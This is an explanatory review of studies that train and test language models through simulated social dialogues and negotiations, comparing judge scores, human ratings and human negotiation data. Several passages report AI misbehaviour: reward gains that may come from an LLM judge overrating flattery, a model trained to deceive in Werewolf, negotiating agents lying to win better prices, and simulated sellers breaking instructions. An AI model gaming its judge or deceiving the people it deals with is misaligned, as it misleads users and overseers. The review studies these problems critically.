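Yu and colleagues calculated similar rewards for building the relationship and for gaining knowledge, then put all three rewards on a common scale and averaged them. They trained a separate *reward model* to predict this average from the conversation so far, because the rest of the conversation does not exist yet during reinforcement learning. The conversational model scored 7.81 on the hardest scenes when the reward model's training labels were based on the whole conversation, but only 6.69 when they were based on just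 the preceding turns, no better than the 6.76 from imitation alone.

The trained model was Qwen2.5-7B, another small open model. With GPT-4o as its partner it scored 7.17 on the hardest scenes, and GPT-4o in the same role scored 6.97. To find out whether the model was exploiting its judge, Yu and colleagues repeated the test with five different judges and five different partners. The improvement persisted, and they conclude that there was no exploitation. They also had people rate conversations from three trained models, with these goal scores on the hardest scenes:

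| Training method | GPT-4o's score | Human score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SOTOPIA-π | 6.84 | 5.41 | 1.43 |
| Reinforcement learning, goal reward only | 7.21 | 5.80 | 1.41 |
| SOTOPIA-RL, all three rewards | 7.81 | 5.89 | 1.92 |

Reinforcement learning with the goal reward raised the score given by GPT-4o by 0.37 and the score given by human raters by 0.39. Adding the other two rewards raised GPT-4o's score by another 0.60, but the human score by only 0.09. Most of the second gain in GPT-4o's score may therefore come from features that GPT-4o scores highly and people do not. Switching to another LLM judge would not reveal this if that judge also scored those features highly.

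GPT-4o's scores for SOTOPIA-RL also had the highest correlation with the human scores, at 0.87. This is consistent with the overrating because a correlation measures whether two raters order the conversations similarly, and adding two points to every score leaves it unchanged. A judge can be good at picking the better of two conversations by one model and still exaggerate how much that model has improved.

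### Planning over a whole conversation

SOTOPIA-RL trains the model on one turn at a time. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SocialRL*, instead train on complete conversations, so that an early remark can earn credit for what it makes possible later. Before the last turn, the reward is

R_t = 0.3 × P_t

and at the last turn the score for the final outcome is added to it. *P_t* is a weighted average of six scores for the current remark: progress towards the goal, strategy, attention to the relationship, consistency with the character, coherence and general quality. For each of the six, a reward model writes two to four yes-or-no criteria that fit the scene, and the score is the share that the remark meets. The weights favour rapport early in the conversation, the goal in the middle, and a balance of the two near the end. A second network estimates how much reward is still to come from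 any point in the dialogue, which lets the training method compare a remark's results with what was to be expected.

In one test scene, the model plays Ethan, who has to get Benjamin to play a board game faster without annoying him. Before training, the model politely agrees with everything until Benjamin himself proposes a time limit. After training, it suggests a timer, accepts Benjamin's offer of ninety seconds and holds him to it.

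SocialRL raised goal achievement by an average of 9.2 percentage points across four small models and four sets of scenes. Much of this came from the weakest model, Gemma-3-4B, which gained 21.8 points on both the SOTOPIA-π scenes and AgentSense, while the other three models gained an average of 7.0 and 5.6 points, respectively. Llama 3.1 8B was already at 86.0% on AgentSense and rose to 87.2%. On the SOTOPIA-π scenes, GPT-5.5 scored 69.0% without this training, compared with 59.6% for the best trained model.

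After training with SOTOPIA-RL, Qwen2.5-7B reached its goal more often (48.6%, up from 42.3%) but did less for the relationship. SocialRL improved both. LLM judges produced all these figures. People rated only 100 dialogues, as an audit, and their goal-achievement ratings had a correlation of 0.93 with the judge's. For the reason given above, the judge's scores could still exaggerate the gain. Wang and colleagues list excessive compromise among the remaining faults, so training has not fully removed the agreeable habits of scripted dialogue.

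### Rewards when the judge is noisy

LLM judges also give different scores to nearly identical conversations. Wang, Chong and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing Social Intelligence in LLMs with Hierarchical Reasoning and Utterance-Level Goal Rewarding*, designed a reward that allows for this. Their model first writes a strategy for the turn and then a remark that carries it out. If the goal score was *s* before the remark and changes by *g*, the goal reward is

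r = (ĝ + 1)/2, with ĝ = g/(10 − s) for a rise and ĝ = g/s for a fall

A remark that raises the score from 6 to 8 covers half the remaining distance to 10, so ĝ is 0.5 and the reward is 0.75. A remark that lowers the score from 6 to 3 gets a reward of 0.25.

At each turn, the model drafts several remarks. If their goal scores vary widely, the goal reward applies. If the scores are nearly equal, the differences between them are probably noise, and each draft instead earns a reward for following the strategy. Either reward then shrinks if the remark repeats word pairs from the model's previous turn. Switching between the two rewards protects against random errors by the judge but not against a consistent bias. If the judge always overrates flattery, flattering and plain drafts will get clearly different scores, and the biased goal reward will apply.

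The trained Qwen2.5-7B scored 8.78 on all scenes and 7.65 on the hardest scenes, compared with 8.19 and 6.97 for GPT-4o. GPT-4o dates from 2024, so outscoring it is less impressive than it sounds. Three quarters of the improvement on all scenes came from imitation, which raised the model's score from 6.74 to 8.27 before reinforcement learning began.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave the training rewards and GPT-4o judged the test, so the model at least could not benefit from one judge's quirks in both. In a small human evaluation, three linguistics graduate students looked at 50 moments from the hardest scenes and jointly chose the best of three models' strategies and remarks. They preferred the full method, but the other two were versions of the same model trained in a different order, so the evaluation doesn't show how the method compares with GPT-4o.

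### One model in every role

Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *One Model, All Roles*, remove the separate partner. At turn *t*, the model *f* writes a remark for each participant *i* from the shared conversation *c* and that participant's private role *p*, and the program adds all the remarks to the conversation:

y_i,t = f(c_t, p_i)

c_(t+1) = c_t + {y_1,t, …, y_n,t}

The developer only has to supply the roles, a rule for ending the conversation and a reward for each participant at the end. Each participant's secrets stay hidden from the others, as in agents mode. But everyone speaks at the same time, so no one can respond to a remark made in the same turn.

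GPT-5 scored each participant at the end of each SOTOPIA scene, and the training method divided the credit first among turns and then among the words within each turn. Jiang and colleagues then had the trained model hold 100 conversations with an untrained copy. They report moderate gains on the scores used in training and larger gains on new measures such as willingness to compromise. GPT-5 also judged these conversations, and no human rated or joined them.

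One of the printed examples shows how such a reward can mislead. A character who wants fried chicken promises his health-conscious friend a salad bar tomorrow. Jiang and colleagues count this as a skill, and between real friends it might be one. But the simulation ends before the promise is due, so the promise can raise both characters' scores without ever being kept. A model trained this way has no reason to promise only what it can deliver.

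They also trained a model on Werewolf, a party game in which a few hidden werewolves try to keep the villagers from voting them out. The winning side gets the reward, so no judge is needed. The werewolves' win rate rose from about 55% to 72%. A win rate is firmer evidence of improvement than a judge's score, but this result shows only that the model became better at deceiving other models in a game.

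Even a reward based on winning can reinforce bad remarks. One side always wins in Werewolf, however badly everyone plays, and every remark by the winners gets credit. The models began to repeat the game's instructions and mix languages. To address this, Jiang and colleagues first trained the models on good conversations, including games between human experts. They also had GPT-5 cancel the reward for any remark that failed a basic quality check, and stopped early when too many remarks failed. They report that training collapsed without these measures.

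### Role-played scenes and real survey answers

The methods described so far measure success in the same kind of simulation that they use for training. In *Cultural Learning-Based Culture Adaptation of Language Models*, Liu, Korhonen and Gurevych (2025) also tested their method, CLCA, outside the simulation. CLCA uses GPT-4 to adapt SOTOPIA-π's scenes to a culture, for instance by moving one from a London bar to a teahouse in Suzhou. Two copies of Llama 3.1 70B act out each scene, and GPT-4 filters the results. It also records the intention behind each turn and whether it reflects a cultural expectation, such as modesty towards someone older. Smaller models then learn to produce both the conversations and the intentions.

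For the test, the trained models answered 44 questions from the World Values Survey in the role of 1,000 actual respondents from each of five countries (Britain, China, Germany, Japan and Mexico). Liu and colleagues compared the answers by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the *M* questions:

D = (1/M) Σ_i Σ_k P_i(k) log [P_i(k) / Q_i(k)]

*P_i*(*k*) is the share of the model's answers to question *i* that were option *k*, and *Q_i*(*k*) is the same share for the real respondents. D is 0 if the two distributions are the same.

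Six of the seven models moved closer to the survey, most only slightly. Llama 3.1 8B improved the most, from 0.601 to 0.511, and its answers matched those of the individual respondents 39.7% of the time, up from 31.6%. Qwen2.5 7B became slightly worse.

To see whether the social content mattered, Liu and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on other material. Multi-turn conversations about mathematics lowered the divergence to 0.582, and the role-played conversations without the intentions lowered it to 0.570, which is hardly better. The intentions alone did not lower it. Training on the conversations and intentions together lowered it to 0.511, so a model seems to learn much about values from the conversations only when they come with an explanation of what is culturally expected in them.

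Real people supplied the survey answers, which makes this a better test than using another LLM judge. But the test does not show that the models talk more appropriately, since a model could match German opinions on trust and still address a German professor in the wrong way. Liu and colleagues also warn that the role-played scenes may contain stereotypes and caricatures.

### AMIE: simulated patients and patient actors

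*Towards Conversational Diagnostic AI* (Tu, Palepu and colleagues, 2024) describes AMIE, a Google system that asks patients about their symptoms by text chat and suggests diagnoses. Google trained it on simulated conversations as well as real ones, then tested it with human partners. The developers had 89,027 real transcripts for training, but these covered only 168 conditions and reasons for a visit. They also considered the transcripts noisy, with slang, sarcasm and interruptions. In each round of training, they added 11,686 simulated consultations. These covered 5,230 conditions, so they increased the variety of the training data more than its size.

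AMIE itself played all the parts in these consultations, in the following steps:

1. It wrote a patient's history from web pages about the condition.
2. A patient agent and a doctor agent talked until a moderator agent decided that the consultation was over.
3. A critic agent, which had the correct diagnosis, commented on the doctor's questions and manner.
4. The doctor agent started again with the same patient and tried to do better. This happened twice.
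5. The developers trained AMIE on the improved dialogues together with the real transcripts and other medical data, and the new version went back to the first step.

The fourth step could cause the same kind of leak as in the scripted party conversations. The doctor agent still has its earlier attempts in the prompt when it starts again, so it may ask about a decisive symptom that a doctor meeting the patient for the first time would have no reason to suspect. The patient agent also has instructions to answer honestly, which real patients do not always do.

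In the test, 20 trained patient actors played 149 cases, each once with AMIE and once with one of 20 primary care doctors, in random order and without being told which was which. AMIE's lists of possible diagnoses were more accurate than the doctors'. Specialist doctors rated AMIE higher on 28 of 32 criteria, and the actors rated it higher on 24 of 26. The primary care doctors were at some disadvantage because they do not normally see patients by text chat. Still, the test is much stronger evidence than a score from an LLM judge, because the actors could misunderstand, hesitate or take offence.

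The study is weaker evidence that the simulated consultations themselves helped, since the actors did not meet a version of AMIE trained without them. Tu and colleagues also had AMIE diagnose the cases from the doctors' conversations, and it did about as well as it had from its own. Its advantage in diagnosis therefore came from interpreting the answers, not from asking better questions, which is the skill one would expect practice consultations to teach. The simulation may have contributed more to the actors' ratings of AMIE's manner. Google also used actors in two later studies of AMIE, *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management* (2025), in which each patient returns for several visits, and *Advancing Conversational Diagnostic AI with Multimodal Reasoning* (2025), in which patients send photographs and test results.

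### What repeated training can lose

AMIE's later versions learned partly from dialogues that earlier versions had written. If a developer repeats this enough times, the model may lose the rarer things people say and do, which is called *model collapse*. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations contains a certain reaction and each round of training uses 1,000 conversations. The chance that a given round has no example of the reaction is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. Once the model stops producing the reaction, later rounds have no examples to relearn it from.

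Filtering is the usual protection against bad dialogues, but it can speed up this loss. Suppose a model's simulated buyers refuse 30% of offers, and a filter keeps refusals half as often as deals because the judge gives failed negotiations low scores. The refusal rate falls to 18% after one round of training, 10% after two and 5% after three. If half the data in every round comes from real conversations, in which 30% of offers are refused, the rate settles at about 21% instead. This calculation assumes that a model exactly reproduces the proportions in its training data, which real models do not, but it shows why including human conversations in every round helps, even if it cannot undo the filter's bias.

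The experiments are consistent with this account but don't really test it. Training Mistral-7B only on its own dialogues lowered its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, from 49.2 to 43.5, while the version first trained to imitate GPT-4 scored 48.6. AMIE's developers included the same real transcripts in every round. RENOVI's norm classifier did best when trained on a mixture of human and synthetic dialogues. But SOTOPIA-π's model was trained on its own output for only one round, which is too few to show a gradual loss, and AMIE's test with actors measured the quality of the final system without checking whether its dialogues had stayed varied.

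### Whether a more faithful simulator trains a better assistant

A model can also adapt too closely to its simulated partner, much as the agent that Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned on scripts learned to close nearly every deal. Suh and colleagues isolated this effect by training copies of their assistant that differed only in the simulated user they trained with. Besides the simulator given only instructions and the one fine-tuned on real users' messages, they tried one that began with a real user's first message and one given a random trait such as impatience. The real messages came from WildChat, a large collection of chatbot conversations.

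They first compared each trained assistant with the untrained one on WildBench, a set of difficult requests from real users. The judges were LLMs that had not been used in the training.

| Simulated user in training | Share of comparisons won against the untrained assistant |
|---|---|
| Instructions only | 55.4% |
| Real first message | 59.9% |
| Random trait | 61.3% |
| Fine-tuned on real users' messages | 68.4% |

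Training with more realistic simulators produced better assistants. In tests with human participants, the assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator won 57% of direct comparisons with the one trained with the simplest role-play. Suh and colleagues did not give participants the assistants trained with real first messages or random traits, so only LLM judges have compared those with the others.

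Assistants trained on role-played conversations did about equally well whether a 14-billion or a 32-billion-parameter model played the user. When Suh and colleagues instead fine-tuned the user models on real messages, the share of wins rose with model size, from 67.9% at 7 billion parameters to 75.0% at 32 billion. They suggest that a stronger model writes more fluently but not more like a user, unless it learns from real users. Developers may therefore be unable to improve role-played training data by switching to a stronger model, although the largest models tested were far smaller than today's best.

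The assistants were also tested with simulated users they had not been trained with. The assistant trained with the simplest role-play simulator scored 88.5 out of 100 with that simulator but only 72.9 with the fine-tuned one, whose messages were vaguer and left more out. The assistant trained with the fine-tuned simulator scored 88.7 and 82.5 with the same two simulators. Its lead over an assistant trained with one of the other role-play simulators grew as the conversations became longer. A developer who can't afford a user study can test an assistant on a simulator it wasn't trained with, preferably one trained on human messages. A sharp drop in score suggests that the assistant has learned the habits of its training simulator.

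The better simulator made the most difference in creative writing, role-play and editing. It made no clear difference in mathematics and programming, where an answer is right or wrong whatever the user is like. Social advice is closer to the first group, so the choice of simulator probably matters a great deal there. The best simulator in this study depended on a huge collection of real conversations, which a developer of social advice does not have, and the experiment does not show how few conversations would be enough. It suggests that the slang and interruptions that AMIE's developers saw as noise are worth keeping in transcripts used to train a simulated user.

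## Simulated negotiations compared with human ones

A simulated seller may sound natural and still accept a price that a person in the same position would refuse. Such a fault is easier to measure in negotiations than in most conversations, because researchers can count the offers and concessions and record how each negotiation ends. They can also have people negotiate over the same thing with the same instructions for comparison.

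In an example house sale, the seller will accept no less than $225,000 and the buyer will pay no more than $235,000, but neither tells the other. These limits are their *reservation prices*, and the range between them is the *zone of possible agreement*, with a midpoint of $230,000. If the seller advertises the house at $240,000, that figure may act as an *anchor*, a number that pulls later offers towards it. A negotiation that ends without a deal is an *impasse*. An impasse here would leave both sides worse off, but if the buyer would pay no more than $220,000, it would be the only sensible outcome.

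Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, measure a deal by each side's surplus,

s = u − b

where *u* is what the deal is worth to that side and *b* is what it would have without the deal. The two surpluses together make up the *pie*. At $228,000 the seller's surplus is $3,000 and the buyer's is $7,000, so the buyer gets 70% of a $10,000 pie.

These figures measure how successfully the agents negotiate, not how closely they resemble people. If people with these limits usually settle near $230,000, an agent that always gets $235,000 outperforms them as a seller but simulates them less accurately than an agent that also settles near $230,000.

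### What NegotiationArena measured

Developers, including SocialMind's, often cite NegotiationArena to support role-play between LLM agents. In *How Well Can LLMs Negotiate?*, Bianchi, Chia and colleagues (2024) built it to compare the bargaining skill of GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2 and Claude 2.1. In its three games, two agents trade resources, divide $100, or haggle over an object that cost the seller 40 units of an invented currency and is worth 60 to the buyer. Each model played each opponent 60 times in each role. The main results are how often each model won and how much it gained. GPT-4 was the best buyer and paid 41 on average, which left the sellers almost no profit.

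No person played these games, so the scores can't show whether people would bargain the same way. Bianchi and colleagues compare some patterns with published research on people, and several match. One version of GPT-4, instructed to insult and outwit its opponent, won 82% of the games over the $100 that had a winner, but more of its negotiations failed, so its average gain was about the same as without the instructions. Research on human anger describes a similar trade-off. GPT-4 also tended to propose a price halfway between the last two offers, as people often do.

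The evidence for anchoring is weaker than it looks. Over 100 sales, the seller's first offer and the final price had a correlation of 0.716, but the seller's cost also varied between 20 and 40 across games. A seller with a higher cost would ask for more and need a higher final price, even if the first offer had no influence on the buyer. To isolate anchoring, the researchers would have had to vary the first offer while keeping the cost the same.

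GPT-4 behaved clearly unlike people in one experiment with the *ultimatum game*, in which one player proposes how to split some money and the other can only accept or leave both with nothing. People often reject very unequal splits. GPT-4 accepted practically every offer above zero, the textbook answer for a purely self-interested player, and its reasoning sometimes mentioned the game by name. When Bianchi and colleagues added a turn, which leaves the textbook answer unchanged, GPT-4 became less willing to accept the more unfair offers. A well-known exercise can therefore lead a model to give the textbook answer, while a slightly altered version gets a more human response. Developers who take their scenes from negotiation textbooks should probably change them first.

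### Personas change the price

In *How Far Can LLMs Emulate Human Behavior?*, Jeon, Suh and colleagues (2025) used the same selling game to test personas. Six models played 1,737 rounds, with each buyer and seller given one of seven personas. A seller won if the price was above 50. Competitive sellers won 65% of their rounds and got 56 on average, while altruistic sellers won 15% and got about 44. A persona can change the outcome of a negotiation as well as its wording, which helps developers who want varied dialogues.

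The study has no human data, so despite its title, these results also measure success. The prices give some reason for doubt too. The average price was 41.35 when the buyer won and 59.53 when the seller won, so on average a winning buyer took 93% of the bargaining range and a winning seller took 98%. Jeon and colleagues count both failed negotiations and even splits as draws, and these made up only 5.5% of rounds, so impasses were rare.

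*Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* (2026) tested whether personality traits have the same effects in models as in people. It compared recorded human disputes with simulated ones, giving the agents the same scenarios and matching personality profiles. Neuroticism was the strongest predictor of strategic outcomes among people, while extraversion and agreeableness had stronger effects among the models. A developer who gives one agent an anxious persona and another an agreeable one will get different negotiations, but they may not differ in the way that anxious and agreeable people do. *Evaluating Behavioral Alignment in Conflict Dialogue* (2025) uses a similar matched design and also tracks anger from turn to turn, which a comparison of final deals would miss.

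### Five agents that almost never agree

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, distinguishes two jobs a model can do in a negotiation. A *solver* looks for the best move, while a *sampler* produces the range of things people might plausibly do, including late concessions, mediocre deals and occasional failures. Pretraining on human text pushes a model towards sampling, and post-training pushes it towards solving. A developer who simulates people needs a sampler, but companies sell their newest models mainly as solvers.

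To test models as samplers, Andric had five agents negotiate a regulation for up to fifteen turns. Two of the three scenarios concerned limits on banks' trading. The parties in these were the regulator, two banks, an industry association and a public-interest group. The industry was divided in one scenario and united in the other. In the third scenario, an electricity authority and four groups of users and suppliers negotiated who would lose power first in an emergency. Each agent had a private list of ranked goals and limits. On its turn, an agent saw the last five turns, chose to support, oppose, concede, make a counterproposal or leave, and gave a short explanation. All agents knew that the regulator or electricity authority would decide any issue still open at the end.

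A fixed rule then classified the ending from the last ten turns, without an LLM judge. The ending counted as a compromise if at least 30% of those turns were concessions and two or more agents made them. It counted as a consensus if at least 80% of the turns were support or concessions and nobody objected in the final round. Otherwise the authority decided, which meant the negotiation had failed.

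Andric ran each model 15 times per scenario under each of three conditions. In the first, the agents had no private notes. In the second, the provider's reasoning mode was on, so the model could think privately before it answered. In the third, each agent kept a private notebook and rewrote it at every turn. The notebook had five headings: the agent's own concessions, the others' concessions, the current state, an assessment of its opponents, and open issues.

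| Model | Agreements without notes | With reasoning | With self-written notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 43 of 45 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 41 of 45 |
| GPT-4.1 | 1 of 45 | no such mode | 32 of 45 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 45 | 0 of 45 | 25 of 45 |

Without the notebook, 314 of 315 negotiations ended without agreement. With it, 141 of 180 reached one.

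### More varied moves, the same ending

Reasoning changed how the agents negotiated without changing how the negotiations ended. Andric measured the variety of moves in each run by normalised entropy,

Ĥ = −Σ p_i log₂ p_i / log₂ 5

where *p_i* is the share of turns that used action *i*. The value is 0 if the agents only ever make one kind of move and 1 if they use all five equally often. For DeepSeek with reasoning in the electricity scenario it was 0.54, about as high as with the notebook. At least one agent softened its position in 93% of these runs, and no two runs followed the same sequence of moves. All 15 still failed. Andric read their final turns and found that in each one some party was still rejecting another's central demand, so the classification rule had not overlooked any agreements.

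GPT-5.2 with reasoning, by contrast, made a counterproposal in all 225 of its turns in each scenario. A developer who checked only for variety would reject GPT-5.2 and approve DeepSeek, although both produced the same ending every time.

DeepSeek had a lower output limit than the other models in the reasoning condition, so Andric reran its 45 negotiations with the higher limit. Two reached an agreement. Reasoning may therefore help very occasionally, but far less than the notebook does.

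Several further tests narrow down why the notebook worked. More room to write, free private reflection, a higher temperature and notebooks with other headings made no difference. The agents still compromised in all ten runs when the notebook avoided the vocabulary of concession, so that vocabulary did not prompt them to concede.

In another test, the program gave each agent a ready-made summary, and all 15 runs failed. Andric concludes that the model has to write the notes itself. That may be right, but the summary contained only each party's record of softening its position and the number of turns left, without a list of open issues or an assessment of the opponents. Every summary also began by stating that nobody had yielded, which gave the agents little encouragement to yield first. Giving one agent's finished notebook to another would have been a fairer test.

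### Hand-coded agents and the plausibility screen

One objection is that the agents were right to hold out. If the authority will decide anyway and refusal costs nothing, there may be little reason to concede. Andric answers this with simple programs that play the divided-industry scenario under the same rules. One of them concedes at turn *t* of *T* with probability

(t/T)^β

where β varies between agents from 0.5 to 3. With β = 1, the chance is 20% at turn 3 and 80% at turn 12. Groups of these agents agreed in 14 of 15 runs. With some random moves added, they agreed in 13, as did a group with mixed strategies. Agents that accepted once they had seen enough movement from others agreed in 7. Agents that conceded only after someone else had done so never agreed, and neither did agents that never conceded. These last two resemble DeepSeek and GPT-5.2 with reasoning.

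The programs show that agreement is possible under the rules and that one side has to concede first, but not that conceding first is wise. They are coded to concede regardless of the goals in the private briefs, and the scenarios assign no value to the possible outcomes. The objection therefore still has some merit. But the same models stopped holding out as soon as they kept notes, which would be strange if holding out were plainly the best policy.

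To decide whether the endings are believable, Andric uses a *plausibility screen*, which rejects a simulation if nearly all its runs end the same way. The screen is two-sided, so it rejects constant compromise as well as constant failure. It also allows for chance. If all *n* runs fail, the lower end of the 95% confidence interval for the true failure rate is

n / (n + 3.84)

That is 0.80 for 15 runs and 0.97 for the 135 runs with reasoning. Human negotiations fail less uniformly. People reject about 16% of offers in ultimatum games, and when American agencies negotiate rules with affected parties, roughly a third of proceedings reach full consensus. Andric doesn't treat these as target rates because the settings differ too much. The screen rejects only simulations in which one ending is so common that no known human setting is similar.

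With the notebook, Gemini's agents fail the screen because they agree too often. They compromised in 42 of 45 runs, with a lower confidence limit of 0.82. The notebook condition thus shows that the models can reach agreement, but the notebook does not make them realistic. GPT-5.2 with notes agreed less often, in 5 and 7 of 15 runs in the two banking scenarios, and those rates would pass the screen. Passing would not be enough to show that its negotiations are realistic, since outcomes decided by a coin toss would also pass.

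No people played Andric's scenarios, so nobody knows how often people would have agreed. The classification rule might also need changing for human negotiations, because people often settle just before a deadline. If all five parties made counterproposals for ten turns and then supported a deal in the last five, the rule would count the negotiation as a failure, because support would make up only half of the last ten turns.

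The near-total failure also depends on the set-up. Each agent saw only the last five turns, whereas SOTOPIA's agents see the whole conversation. In PieArena's two-party negotiations, models without notes closed between 79% and 96% of their deals with each other. In the second-hand sales that Zhou and colleagues simulated with older models, separate agents usually failed to agree, while scripts nearly always ended in a deal. Simulated negotiators can therefore agree far too often or hardly ever, depending on how the developer arranges the conversation, so no single correction would fix both problems.

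### Selling the same house

*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compares simulated negotiations with human ones, which Andric's study does not. The human negotiations come from an earlier experiment about the house described above. Four small OpenAI models negotiated over the same house 100 times each, with the same model as buyer and seller.

Shah and colleagues fitted a curve to each side's offers:

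y(x) = d + b tanh(ax − c)

Here *y* is the offer at turn *x*. The curve is S-shaped, so it can represent someone who holds firm, gives way quickly and then holds firm again. The parameter *b* is half the distance the negotiator moves, *a* sets the speed of that move, and *c* sets its timing. Shah and colleagues call *d* the anchor. It is the level around which the offers centre, although they describe it in places as the opening offer. It was slightly higher for the human buyers than for the human sellers, which would make no sense for opening offers.

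| Negotiators | Median price | Centre of buyer's offers | Centre of seller's offers | Turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | $230,000 | $230,500 | $229,500 | 5.6 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $225,000 | $227,500 | 6.2 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $225,000 | $226,500 | 5.8 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $228,000 | 5.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | $227,000 | 5.3 |

People usually split the gains from a deal evenly, while two of the models typically gave them all to the buyer. The results hardly changed when the two sides could exchange only numbers, so the models' way of talking was not the cause. The models took about as many turns as people, and their prices were no less varied. The middle half of prices spanned a range $1,000 to $1,700 wide for people and $1,400 to $2,000 wide for the models. Checking only how much the prices varied would have missed the difference here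 too.

Part of the gap may come from the instructions. Shah and colleagues print two buyer prompts, both from a later part of the experiment, and both give the buyer a target price of $225,000. If the main prompt did the same, the simulated buyers were following instructions when they centred their offers there. This would not explain why the sellers gave in. Several revealed their lowest price early, although their instructions forbade it.

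The timing of concessions differed mainly on the buyer's side. Shah and colleagues calculate a rigidity index, 1 − 1.32/(|*a*|*T*), where *T* is the number of turns. It is close to 1 when concessions come in a short burst and close to 0 when they are spread evenly. Human buyers scored 0.64, while LLM buyers scored between 0.01 and 0.39. Sellers were much more similar, with humans scoring 0.72 and LLMs between 0.56 and 0.74. An adviser trained on these dialogues might learn roughly when sellers concede, but it would predict steady concessions from buyers, when real buyers hold back and then concede in a short burst.

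The models also chose different tactics from people. Listening and asking sympathetic questions was the most common approach among people, at 30%, but made up less than 5% for every model. GPT-4.1-nano relied on a strong opening position and gradual concessions in half of its cases, compared with 18% for people. GPT-4.1 assigned these labels, which agreed only moderately with those of human annotators, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain the sixfold difference in sympathetic listening.

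In the later part of the experiment, the prompts gave one or both sides a strong or weak position, for example a seller in no hurry or a buyer under pressure to move. When the prompts also included details about the house, GPT-4o-mini's median price was $225,000 in all six versions. GPT-4.1-nano's was $235,000 in five of the six, including the one where only the seller was desperate. There are no human results for these versions, so the size of the error is unknown. But people can't learn how to use a strong position or cope with a weak one from simulations where the price stays the same whoever is desperate.

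Shah and colleagues conclude that better models do not negotiate better, but four small models from one company are weak evidence for this. Results from PieArena, which includes much stronger models, contradict their conclusion.

### The same gains from different offers

*Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) provides the most closely matched comparison. Its 216 human participants traded coloured chips in groups of three. A green chip was worth 50 cents to everyone. Each player had a private value for every other colour, between 10 cents and a dollar. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, the first can swap it for the second's green chip, gaining 30 cents while the second gains 40. Each player proposed three trades per game and was paid their gains from one of two games.

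Qian and colleagues then replayed every game with LLM agents in the same starting positions. They also wrote a *Bayesian agent*, a program that estimates the other players' values from the trades they accept or refuse and proposes the trade with the highest expected gain for itself. With three colours, people achieved 59% of the highest possible total gain and GPT-4o 62%. The Bayesian agents reached up to 80%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro stayed below 46% in all versions of the game.

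Judged by this total, GPT-4o is an excellent stand-in for people, but its offers were quite different from theirs. People usually asked for about as many chips as they gave and tried to make some profit. GPT-4o often gave more than it asked for, sometimes five chips for one, and proposed more trades that would have lost it money than people did. Other copies of GPT-4o readily accepted these offers, so the group did very well. The Bayesian agents asked for more than they gave, and the other players often refused.

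A group of agents can therefore match the human total because its members are generous to each other. An agent trading with real people, who look for a profit, would probably lose. The players could not talk, so the study does not test how agents argue or persuade, but it does show that excessive agreement can appear in the offers themselves. Both models date from 2024, and newer ones may be less generous.

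### Better negotiators than people

PieArena includes newer models and is the best evidence of their negotiating skill. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business students negotiate a job offer in which both sides could gain by giving way on the points they cared about less. The students achieved 87% of the largest possible combined gain on average. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96%, significantly more, while GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 achieved about 80%, significantly less. GPT-5.2 achieved 92%, which was not significantly different from the students' result.

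GPT-5 also negotiated directly with students near the end of their course. When they negotiated only over price, GPT-5 took 60% of the value at stake. In a second job negotiation, the students took 54%, a lead small enough to be due to chance.

These impressive results matter to anyone who wants an agent to bargain for them, but they are a drawback for simulation. Students miss 13% of the pie and GPT-5 misses only 4%, so job negotiations between copies of GPT-5 would contain too few of the missed opportunities that a training program for negotiators needs to show. Giving an agent extra steps to track the other side's interests and plan ahead raised the share GPT-5 captured to 97%, further from the students' 87%. The same steps raised Claude Opus 4.5 to 90%, closer to the human average. Whether the steps make a model more humanlike therefore depends on whether it starts above or below that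 average.

The agents also lied. An LLM judge gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a lie rate of 23% when the negotiation covered several issues and 50% when it covered only price. Models play fictional schemers badly, but they deceive readily enough when a lie helps them get a better price. Zhu and colleagues do not report a lie rate for the students, so we can't tell whether the agents lied more or less than the students did.

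Supply-chain experiments produced similar results. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) reports that agents reached agreement in 98.9% of negotiations and realised 95.4% of the possible gains. They took almost three rounds on average, while a perfectly rational pair would need 1.25. When delay has a cost, the agents realise only 66.2% of the possible gains, compared with 96.4% for the rational pair. The rational pair is a mathematical model, and people don't negotiate perfectly either, so the extra rounds could make the agents more or less like people.

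*Personality Engineering with AI Agents* (Vaccaro and Curhan, 2026) describes the evidence as mixed. Some of the research it cites reports strong connections between negotiations among people and negotiations among AI agents, and some reports important differences.

### Tactics in Diplomacy

*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) used messages that people had written for their own purposes, whereas the negotiations described so far were exercises set by researchers. Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for control of Europe and make private, unenforceable promises to each other. Li and colleagues took 1,000 exchanges from online games and had three open models each write a reply in place of one of the players.

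A language model then marked which of eight tactics each message contained, such as discussing a move, building rapport, apologising or reassuring. For every speaker, Li and colleagues averaged the marks into a list of eight numbers, **m** for a model and **h** for people, and calculated the distance between them:

L2 = √Σ_j (m_j − h_j)²

All three models differed substantially from people. A version of Llama trained on the output of a reasoning model differed most, and was furthest off in discussing moves and sharing information. All three also had trouble with personal thoughts and reassurance.

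Fine-tuning on 18,420 human messages made every model write more like people, especially in rapport, compliments and apologies, but the models still had difficulty with personal thoughts and reassurance. This is encouraging for developers who have some real negotiations to train on. However, Li and colleagues kept only messages from phases in which the player gained territory, so the models learned to imitate people who were winning.

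The measure may partly reflect message length rather than tactics. Li and colleagues count each tactic once per message and then divide by the number of sentences, so an apology scores 1 if it takes one sentence and 0.25 if it takes four. Models tend to write more than people do, so some of the gap may come from longer messages, and some of the improvement may come from the fine-tuned models writing shorter ones. The models also wrote only single replies, and nobody checked whether they would keep a promise three turns later or notice that an ally had broken one.

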